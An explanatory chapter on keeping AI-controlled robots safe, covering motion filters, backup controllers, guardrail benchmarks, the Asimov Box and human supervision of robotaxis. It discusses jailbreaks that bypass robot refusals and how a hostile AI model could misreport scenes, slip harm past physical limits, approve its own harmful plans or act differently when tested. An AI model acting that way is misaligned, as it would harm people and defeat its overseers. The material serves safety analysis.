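This works only if the robot can brake hard enough. To stay within the limit, a robot moving at 1 metre per second must brake at 2 metres per second squared, and the robot in the table can brake at 3.3. The condition is harder to meet when a person is walking towards the robot. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the condition becomes v ≤ 2d − 1.6, so the robot must have stopped by the time the person is 80 centimetres away and must back away if the person comes closer. If a wall behind the robot prevents this, no command meets the condition.

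Parma and colleagues built a barrier function from the separation rule in ISO 10218. It predicts how close a person will come while the robot brakes, based partly on whether the person is speeding up or slowing down. One version could swerve freely and completed 994 laps in the time a robot with standard monitoring completed 41. But it reached only 63% of the points on its route and swung into the operator's workspace. A version that had to stay near its planned path completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points. If it finds no safe command, it brakes as hard as it can. Even so, in a test with a real arm, a person who moved quickly could get closer than the minimum distance while the arm was still moving towards them, because the arm couldn't reverse instantly.

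Researchers now put similar filters between AI models and robot arms. In *WBAG*, Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 simulated episodes of tabletop tasks in which an AI model moved the arm. They counted an episode as safe if the robot didn't move any object unrelated to the task by more than a centimetre. Without a filter, 21% of episodes were safe. A simple filter that guarded only the area around the gripper raised this to 71%, and one that guarded the whole arm and the object in its grip raised it to 97%. When the researchers left the held object out of the second filter, the figure fell to 78%. A filter protects only the shapes its designers include, so it needs to account for anything the robot carries, such as a long pole.

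In these tests, the robot finished about 60% of its tasks with the full filter and 59% without it, but without the filter it usually knocked something over on the way.

Moving objects are harder to avoid. In Agarwal's simulations, a filter reduced the share of episodes in which the robot disturbed a hazard from 66% to 27%. In tests on a real arm, someone carried the hazard across the arm's path by hand, and the arm touched it in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without. These are large improvements, but a robot that still touches the hazard in about a fifth of trials isn't ready to carry scissors past people. When Agarwal's filter can't find a safe command, it passes the original one through. Braking, as in Parma and colleagues' design, is the better default for an arm that is fixed in place.

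### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also let a complex controller run a robot and have a simpler one take over only when trouble approaches. *GURU* (2026) credits this design, called the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by Sha, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that a monitor decides which controller runs the machine. The complex controller, which could be an AI model, performs well but isn't guaranteed to be safe, while the other is simple enough to verify.

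Suppose an AI model drives a wheeled robot at 2 metres per second towards the edge of a loading dock, and the backup controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. Braking takes 1 metre, and a 0.1-second delay in switching controllers adds 0.2 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at least 1.2 metres from the edge, even if the AI model was about to turn. A backup that could also steer would let the AI model drive closer to the edge, but it would be harder to verify.

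In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this loss by giving the monitor several backup controllers to choose from. Their mobile robots stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples drove them. They also note that a safety filter's corrections can make a robot chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

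Simplex is attractive mainly because engineers don't have to verify the AI model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for this reason, since realistic systems that learn can't yet be completely verified. The backup has to be a different design, because two copies of the same program would share the same faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours pairing different algorithms or sensors. Simplex is difficult to apply to walking robots, because their backup controller has to keep them balanced or lower them to the ground, which is much harder to verify than braking.

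### Safe motion and safe purpose

The guarantees behind barrier functions and backup controllers hold only if the sensors are accurate. In one of Agarwal's tests, an object moved up to 30 centimetres while the robot worked. The robot disturbed the object in 18% of episodes when the filter had the object's exact position, 22% when the filter tracked it by camera, and 30% when the filter kept using its starting position. Before each episode, a separate AI model named the object in the scene to avoid. In 6 of 624 episodes it gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected a different object.

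These methods also take no account of what an action means, and better sensors wouldn't fix that, because the methods measure only distance, speed and force. A robot can hand a kitchen knife to a small child without breaking any limit in this section. It can approach slowly, hold out the handle, press with almost no force and stay out of all its forbidden zones, and the child can still be injured afterwards when using the knife.

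Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, call the two problems action safety and decision safety. Action safety means keeping the movement within physical limits, which engineers largely understand how to do. Decision safety means choosing an action that is appropriate in the circumstances, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Making the stove a forbidden zone would prevent that, but it would also stop the robot from cooking. Even the filters depend on some judgement of this kind. In Zhen and colleagues' tests, the filter relied on the simulator to identify which objects the robot was supposed to touch, because the geometry of a cup doesn't show whether the robot should pick it up or avoid it. Checking the decision requires a different kind of safeguard, which examines the plan before the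 robot carries it out. Kim and colleagues argue that a robot needs both kinds of protection, and that the AI model must not be able to bypass either.

### The limits under error, misuse and opposition

Physical limits work best against error, because a robot that makes a mistake still moves slowly and presses gently. But limits that rely on sensors can fail when those sensors are wrong. Fences and weak motors don't need such sensors, which is a good reason to prefer them wherever the work allows.

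Preventing misuse depends heavily on who can change the safety settings. As with the emergency stop, taking over the main software is not enough to override these limits. But an intruder who can reprogram the safety controller could raise a speed limit from 0.25 to 2 metres per second, and people may not notice until the robot moves. ISO 10218 now requires manufacturers to assess such threats and protect safety settings against unauthorized changes, including with checksums, which are short codes that no longer match if someone alters a setting. Humanoids may be less well prepared. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and fewer dealt with cybersecurity. These measures don't stop an owner who wants a dangerous robot from taking down the fence or buying a stronger machine, and ISO 10218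 doesn't cover military or household robots.

An AI model working against its operators faces the same barriers as the intruder, and weak motors are again the hardest to bypass. A humanoid that can't push harder than 50 newtons couldn't overpower an adult whatever its software did, but one strong enough to kick in a car door remains dangerous if its force limit is only a setting. Limits that depend on an AI model's interpretation of the scene are much less secure, because the model could misreport it. A hostile model could also do harm while staying within every limit, since unlocking a door, opening a gas tap or swapping two bottles of medicine takes little force and can be done slowly.

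## Checking an AI model's decisions before the robot acts

A robot pouring boiling water tilts the kettle the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Barez uses this example to show that robot safety depends on context, which motion limits don't account for.

A list of banned actions won't work either. A ban on pouring boiling water would stop the robot from making tea. A narrower ban on pouring it onto people would still require the robot to recognise that a hand is under the spout, which is the hard part. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes other hazards that a check of the action alone would miss. Some come from a combination of harmless things, such as carrying a lit candle past a curtain. Some depend on facts the robot lacks, such as who will take the pills it is fetching. Others appear only after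 the robot has finished, such as when a toddler finds the scissors it left on a low table.

Chatbot developers have an easier task than robot developers, because a request for bomb-making instructions is dangerous in any setting, while the danger of a robot's action can depend on its surroundings. Researchers have repeatedly used prompts to bypass the built-in refusals of AI-controlled robots, so those refusals can't be the only protection.

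### Where a check can intervene

Someone might tell a kitchen robot to fill a mug with boiling water while a child sits at the table. Developers can prepare for this by giving the robot's AI model written rules, training it to act safely, or adding guardrails, which are separate checks that can block or change the model's output.

The written rules are known as a robot constitution, and developers usually put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. The idea goes back to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics from 1942. A rule like "a robot may not injure a human being" is too general to guide most decisions in a kitchen, so a useful constitution also needs specific rules like "keep hot liquids away from children". With that rule in its prompt, the model might plan to wait until a nearby child has moved. But it has to recognize that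 the rule applies to the scene and then follow it. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore its safety policy in some simulated runs.

In safety training, developers show the model many examples of safe and unsafe behaviour so that it acts cautiously without a reminder, for example by checking for hands near the mug. Google DeepMind used both a constitution and safety training for its first Gemini Robotics models, according to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026). Nobody can list in advance which kitchens the training prepares a model for.

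*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names three stages at which guardrails can intervene: perception, planning and control. At the perception stage, a guardrail examines the instruction, and often the camera image, before the model starts planning. It could block the job if a child is sitting next to the mug. A planning-stage guardrail reads the finished plan and could reject a route that takes the kettle over the child's head. At the control stage, the guardrail checks each action just before the robot carries it out, so it can stop the pour if the child reaches for the mug. By then, however, the robot is holding a full kettle and needs a safe way to put it down.

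### Refusing in words and complying in action

AI models are much less likely to refuse a dangerous request when they control a robot than when they respond in text. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave models five hazardous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank into a pot of water. Six models refused 72% of these requests in text. When the same models controlled a real two-armed robot, they refused in 18% of 612 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

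The comparison is slightly unfair because the text requests named the objects, while the robot had to recognise them by camera. But the refusal rate stayed at 18% in simulated trials where the researchers told the robot-controlling models what the objects were.

The transcripts from the real robot suggest several causes. Often the model misidentified an object and missed the hazard. In other trials it named the object correctly but drew no conclusion about the danger. Models went along with the burner instruction in 174 trials and never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models warn about these in text. The models also seem to look for danger mainly at the start, since only 12 of 214 refusals came partway through a task. In three trials, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the object was a doll and stabbed it as instructed. This is weak evidence that the robot would hurt a person,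 because a doll can't be injured, but the same model had refused the request every time in text.

A simpler explanation for some of these failures is that nobody asks the model whether it should do the task. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a cheap robot arm. The control program prompted the model only for the next movement towards the user's goal, in tasks such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted all 15 hazardous trials and completed four, failing the rest because it handled the arm clumsily. It mentioned the possible harm in only 3 of 464 calls.

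Grover then showed the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 hazardous instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. One extra question is very easy to add, and these results are a good reason to include it. They don't show that it catches subtler dangers, because each instruction named the place where a child or pet would meet the hazard. The check also used only images from the start of a task, so it would miss a hand that appears later. Grover didn't test whether a safety reminder in the ordinary prompt would work just as well.

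### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models can recognise physical danger. For ASIMOV-2.0, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used generative AI to turn real injury reports and robots' operating limits into realistic images and videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe. One part tests whether the model can judge how likely and how severe an injury would be. Another tests whether it obeys the limits of a particular robot body, for example by declining to lift a box that is too heavy. The video part tests whether it can spot a developing danger in time to step in.

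*ARC* (2026) reports that every major model tested in 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so that figure is best read as a baseline. Jindal and colleagues also found that extra training in reasoning about a robot's limits improved the results.

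ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, tests how well a planning model supervises the model that moves the robot. Parada explains that the planner should refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planning model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and let it resume work only once the area was clear.

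The new model is better than earlier ones, but that doesn't make it fast or reliable enough to protect someone. In a test of finding the exact moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was right 91.3% of the time and off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.5 metres in that time, more than the 1.19-metre safety distance calculated earlier for a fast sensor.

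Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The company's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, written for an earlier action model, recommends adding both a reasoning model and separate low-level safety controllers.

These benchmarks leave out the delay of a whole robot, from camera to motor. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that nobody has yet measured this delay in a safety test on real robots. The delay could greatly affect safety. On simulated city routes cited in the survey, models completed 19.8% of runs safely when the simulation paused while they were computing, but only 0.7% when it kept running.

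### How well guardrails work

Zhu and colleagues built a guardrail system called LEASH that checks a robot's decisions at three points. It reviews the instruction before planning begins and each proposed action before it starts, then checks again just before the robot opens its gripper or pours. At each point, a small AI model receives the current camera images and gives the step a safety score between 0 and 1, and the robot may go ahead only if the score is above a set threshold. The model has to be fast because a task needed ten or more checks, and a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds for each one.

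The researchers tested LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, running each three times, and on 13 tasks with a real robot arm. They counted near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm. In simulation, LEASH cut GPT-6 Astra's harm rate from 11.2% to zero and Gemini 4 Argon's from 9.1% to 5.8%. The weaker GPT-6 Luna still caused harm in 12.7% of runs, down from 61.2%. On the real arm, four of five models caused no harm with LEASH, while Grok 4.7 caused harm in 5 of 13 runs. A model that causes no harm in 13 runs could still have a true harm rate of up to about 20%.

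LEASH added less than 2% to the running time for the two strongest OpenAI models tested. But the four models that caused no harm on the real arm also never completed either the task of moving a cleaver around a person's hand or the task of handing someone a small knife. A robot can avoid harm by doing nothing, so any test of a guardrail also has to measure how much useful work the robot does.

Wang and colleagues did this for six other guardrails. They gave a simulated household robot 300 unsafe instructions, disguised in several ways to get past its refusals, and 300 safe ones. The table shows their results for one version each of four guardrails, with GPT-4o as the robot's planner.

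| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm under attack | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed | Running time (no guardrail = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | – | 64.8% | 1 |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The text of the plan, with a trained classifier | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | About 1 |
| EMBGuard | The text of the plan, with a trained classifier | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | About 1 |
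| RoboSafe | Each action, with checks written by a language model | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm but is practically unusable because it blocked nine out of ten safe tasks. It also read the positions and states of objects directly from the simulator, while a real robot would have to estimate them from its cameras.

The best compromise was a version of Llama Guard that read only the user's instruction, before any planning. It cut harm to 20.1% and blocked only 2.7% of safe tasks. However, the danger in these tests usually lay in the instruction, which favours a guardrail that reads text. Without the camera image, this version could not detect a hand under the spout. Adding the image made Llama Guard and EMBGuard block fewer safe tasks but let through more attacks. LEASH's good results with images suggest that newer models may handle them better, although most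 of its tests did not involve deliberate attacks.

Even a 2.7% false alarm rate could annoy people at home. Llama Guard let 40% of the attacks through, so if one instruction in a thousand is harmful, it would wrongly block about 27 safe instructions per thousand and stop an average of 0.6 harmful ones. With about 45 false alarms for each harmful instruction stopped, many owners would probably look for a way to switch the guardrail off. A guardrail that asks the user to confirm, or lets the robot find a safer plan, would annoy them less than one that only refuses.

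### Inside the model or outside it

Some researchers argue that safety belongs inside the AI model. A well-trained model can use everything it has learned about the request and the scene to choose a safer way to do the job, where a guardrail might only block it. Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but object that when the training fails, nothing stops an unsafe command from reaching the motors. Training data also contain few catastrophic accidents, so a model is trained least on the situations that matter most.

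The outside layer that Kim and colleagues want would therefore share none of the model's parameters or training goals. It would also have one part to judge decisions and another to limit movements, because a model that can judge a decision may be too slow to prevent a collision.

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) gives safeguards inside the model a larger role. It recommends clearer constitutions, safety-related training data and checkpoints at several stages, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). Co-author Hamed Hassani said, "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end." Kim and colleagues would agree, so the two papers differ mainly in emphasis.

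The LEASH results support using both a guardrail and a safe model. In simulation, the check on instructions blocked about half of the unsafe requests, and the stronger planners, which had the same safety policy in their prompts, refused the rest. Weaker planners kept proposing unsafe actions, and some of those actions got past the checks. A guardrail therefore works best around a model that is already fairly safe, but it should still be the final check before the robot acts, because training can fail without warning.

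Several strict checks can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues describe a robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A rule against hot objects near children could make the robot freeze in the middle of the room, still holding the pan. It would be safer for the robot to increase its distance from the child, say from 0.3 to 1 metre, slow down, and put the pan somewhere further away. It should stop and ask for help only if it can't keep that distance.

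### The Asimov Box

A team at Princeton University has built a prototype safeguard for cases where the person giving a robot orders may be dangerous. In *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (2026), Glaser, Bodrova and Silver borrow a design from nuclear inspections, where one part of an instrument handles secret measurements and another handles the information inspectors may see.

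The robot's language model helps the user by turning their request into a sequence of commands. A separate checker receives the commands before they reach the motors. Its only job is to apply the safety rules, and it can amend the commands. Information passes only from the language model to the checker.

The checker doesn't receive the user's request, so any argument there that a dangerous action is fine never reaches it. It also sends nothing back to the language model, which therefore can't learn how the checker responds and adjust its next attempt. If the checker finds a plan unsafe or can't verify it, it drops the plan silently. But this means an honest user may not learn why the robot is standing still, and the language model can't use the objection to make a better plan.

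Hiding the request also removes useful information, because the same commands may be harmless or harmful depending on what the object is. In the team's demonstration, Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, is told to put a metal cube in a shipping container. One cube is aluminium and another is uranium. The checker has to identify which one the robot would be moving, or recognise that it can't tell.

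The checker uses conformal prediction to recognise when it can't tell. This statistical method turns a model's probabilities into a list of answers it can't rule out. Suppose the designers try the checker on 99 example scenes and want the list to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. They look up the probability the checker gave to the right answer in each scene, and find the highest threshold that at least 90 of those 99 probabilities reach. If that threshold is 0.2, the list for a new scene includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. A checker that gives aluminium 0.55, uranium 0.40 and steel 0.05 would list aluminium and uranium. It can try to narrow the list by reasoning from stored knowledge, and if it still isn't confident, it asks for help.

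The 90% guarantee holds only if new scenes resemble the examples, and a malicious user can choose an object unlike those in the examples. If the checker's request for help goes to the person who gave the order, that person can also lie.

A physical test is harder to fool. The checker compares the time and effort a test takes with its expected benefit, which is the chance that the result would change the decision multiplied by how much that change matters. Weighing the cube is quick and very informative, because a 5-centimetre cube weighs about 0.34 kilograms if it is aluminium and 2.4 kilograms if it is uranium. Tungsten is about as heavy as uranium, so after a heavy reading the robot would also need the Geiger counter, which the team included. The approach suits hazards that a simple instrument can detect, but a scale or Geiger counter can't show what someone intends to do with a kitchen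 knife.

### When the checker and the robot share a model

Decision checks help prevent errors, especially when the AI model would recognise the danger if asked, but they help less when the robot fails to see the danger. If a model mistakes a doll for a bag, a second copy examining the same image will probably make the same mistake. A separate camera or a physical test would help more.

Guardrails also make misuse harder, although in Wang and colleagues' tests even the strictest one let some attacks cause harm. An intruder or a malicious owner who can delete the guardrail from the robot's software can remove all of this protection. Separate hardware like the Asimov Box is harder to bypass, provided the motors accept commands only from the box, but an owner with enough time and skill could still rewire the robot.

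Against an AI model that opposes its operators, the checker's independence matters most. Grover's check uses the same model to make decisions and to check them, and it works because the model answers honestly. A model that opposed its operators could approve an instruction to put the knife in the toy basket. The refusal rates the researchers measured may also be higher than in ordinary use, because models could refuse more often when they detect that they are being tested.

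Suppose a robot's model proposes a harmful plan in 10 of 1,000 tasks. An independent checker that misses one harmful plan in ten would let one through. A checker based on the same model might miss eight of the ten, because it has the same weaknesses or the same aims. These figures are invented, but the problem is realistic, since Google built its first planning and action models for robots on the same foundation model, Gemini 2.0, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025). Using another company's checker helps only partly, because Kim and colleagues warn that models from different developers can share training data and so fail in the same cases. They call for ways to measure this overlap.

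A checker should also have its own sensors and examine the actual commands, because a hostile planner could describe a harmful action in harmless words. For actions that could kill someone, it would be sensible to add a check that uses no foundation model, such as a fixed rule, a weighing scale or a person's approval.

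## Keeping a person in charge while the robot works

A person's approval is a good safeguard for a single dangerous action, but a robot may make hundreds of decisions in one job, too many for anyone to examine them all. Whoever runs the robot has to choose which decisions a person sees and how long that person has to respond.

### Four forms of supervision

In direct remote operation, a person steers the robot while watching through its cameras. This suits slow work that the robot can't yet do by itself. When the robotics company 1X opened orders for its household humanoid NEO in October 2025, it planned for staff to steer the robot through unfamiliar chores if the owner agreed.

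Remote operation becomes dangerous when the connection is slow. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven self-driving vehicle companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. In that time, a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 30 centimetres, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres. In letters to Markey, Tesla said it lets remote staff drive a robotaxi only as a last resort and at no more than 16 kilometres per hour, while Aurora (2026) said its staff can't drive its trucks remotely.

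A person can instead approve each action before the robot takes it. This suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as drilling into a wall. May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles, asks its remote staff to approve driving choices that fall outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Approving every decision would take too long. If clearing a table involves 300 decisions and each approval takes five seconds, the approvals alone take 25 minutes.

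A person can also watch the robot work and intervene if something goes wrong, but this prevents harm only if the harm develops slowly enough for the person to react. Suppose a supervisor takes a second to notice that a robot is rolling towards someone and another half-second to press the stop button. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that needs half a second to brake will travel about 2.6 metres before it stops. If the person in its path is closer than that, only an automatic limit can help.

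Finally, the robot can work alone and ask for help when necessary. This suits robots that can wait safely for an answer. Aurora's trucks, for example, are designed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the road, if nobody responds. One supervisor can help many robots without constantly watching a screen, but each robot has to detect when it needs help.

Help on request is also too slow for emergencies. In Santa Monica, a Waymo robotaxi travelling at 27 kilometres per hour braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The remote agent called emergency services after the collision, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

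### How many robots one person can supervise

A robot that can work alone for a long time leaves its supervisor free to attend to others. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and the interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it working well again:

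fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the person can attend to nine other robots like it while it works. Attending to all ten takes up all of the person's time.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats this fan-out as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. People also need time to work out what a robot has been doing before they can help it. If that adds a minute to each interaction, the fan-out drops from ten to seven. Olsen and Goodrich add that larger teams strain the operator's memory more, which makes each interaction harder. They also warn that slowing a robot down can lengthen its neglect time without getting more work done.

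One person can manage ten robots only if they need help one after another. If all ten need it at once, the last one waits 18 minutes while the person spends 2 minutes on each of the other nine. If the working and helping times vary randomly around the same averages (an exponential distribution), a robot waits about four minutes for attention in a team of ten and about one minute in a team of five.

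Neglect time is also an average, and it measures the robot's performance, not its safety. A robot that usually works alone for 18 minutes may still fail after 30 seconds. Fan-out is therefore useful for planning staffing, but it doesn't show that anyone could step in in time to prevent an injury.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

Robotaxis provide some of the best public evidence about supervising many robots at once. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent (Waymo, 2026). The agents answer individual requests, usually within seconds, and then return to a shared pool. They don't watch the cars continuously.

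If every car were on the road and each request took an agent 20 seconds, the agents could handle at most about one request per car every 14 minutes. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff help, so the real rate is not public.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that this is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

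Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The fan-out calculation supports this view, because a staff large enough for an ordinary day can be far too small when the whole fleet has the same problem. The order in which agents help can matter too. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first.

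Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but people will check fewer decisions when road conditions are unusual. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service or bring in more staff. This keeps the human check, though taking cars out of service may leave passengers without a ride. For robots whose mistakes could injure someone, limiting how many operate at once is the safer choice.

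After the blackout, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that governments need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey's office found no U.S. federal standards for remote assistance.

### Why people are bad at watching machines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why watching an automatic system is hard. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

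Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. People also come to trust a machine that has always worked. They may check it less often (automation complacency) or accept its suggestions despite evidence that it is wrong (automation bias).

Someone who rarely controls a robot by hand also gets worse at it, but may have to take over in a situation that was too difficult for the robot. A supervisor whose robot fails only once a year gets almost no practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

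### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car in autonomous mode. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

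| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Is travelling at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Is looking down |
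| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back its brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 63 km/h | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Is travelling at about 60 km/h | Brakes |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

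The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At that speed, the car needed about 22 metres to brake to a stop on that road. If the operator took 1.5 seconds to react, the car would have travelled 30 metres before braking. To stop in time, she therefore had to notice the pedestrian about 2.6 seconds before impact, and she had a clear line of sight for at least 5.6 seconds.

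But she was looking down for most of that time. Over the whole trip, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the drive. A camera inside the car filmed her, but a recording can prevent a crash only if someone acts on it in time.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber's engineers had held back emergency braking because they worried about false alarms, and relied on the operator instead. But the system did not warn her when it first recognised the emergency.

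Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. Robots should keep automatic protection like this even when a person is supervising them.

Companies now take more precautions against remote staff losing attention and skill. Waymo and Aurora restrict personal devices in the workplace, and Tesla says its software detects inattentive operators. Waymo also trains agents on recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months. These precautions are sensible, but the companies' letters don't include results showing how well they work.

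### When the person gives the wrong answer

A supervisor can also make a robot less safe. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

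The companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car may be able to reject a suggested route that would hit a cyclist, because its sensors can detect the cyclist. A wrong answer is harder to reject when the car requested help because it could not resolve the situation itself. One remedy would be to require more checks for risky answers than for cautious ones. A single agent could keep the car stopped, but letting it move near a school bus would require a second agent's approval or clear confirmation from the car's sensors.

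Better answers from agents may not fully solve the problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 over cars passing school buses. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

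### Meaningful human control

The Austin agent could decide whether the car moved, but that doesn't show that the car was under human control in a morally significant sense. Philosophers and engineers call this stronger kind of control "meaningful human control", a concept that came out of debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two necessary conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

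The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can always be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must properly understand what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

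In Austin, the main moral reason to stop was to protect the children, and the main fact was that the bus had its stop arms out. The car met the tracking condition when it stopped but failed it when it drove on, because it followed the agent's answer instead of staying stopped for the stop arms.

Tracing is less clear. People can trace the decision to the agent who answered "No" and to the designers who let one answer release the car. But it would be fair to hold the agent responsible only if they could see the bus well enough, had enough time to examine it, and knew that the car would drive on. If any of these conditions wasn't met, the people who designed the procedure would be mainly responsible. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't establish whether all three were met.

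These conditions don't require someone to watch the robot all the time. An unwatched warehouse robot could meet both if it reliably stops for people and its managers understand its limits. A robot whose supervisor approves every action could fail both if the supervisor can't tell what the actions will do. One weakness is that the conditions don't specify how reliably a robot must respond to reasons or how much a supervisor must understand, so anyone applying them to a real robot has to set those thresholds.

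### Signs that supervision is nominal

An approval rate near 100% is a warning sign, although a very good robot might justify it. If a supervisor approves 998 of 1,000 proposed actions and later checks show that 20 of the 1,000 were unsafe, the supervisor approved at least 18 of the unsafe ones.

Managers can test this directly by occasionally inserting a proposal they know is unsafe, while making sure the robot can't carry it out. If a supervisor rejects all 30 of these test proposals, managers can be 95% confident that the supervisor would miss fewer than about one in ten similar ones. The tests also give supervisors a reason to stay alert on an otherwise quiet shift.

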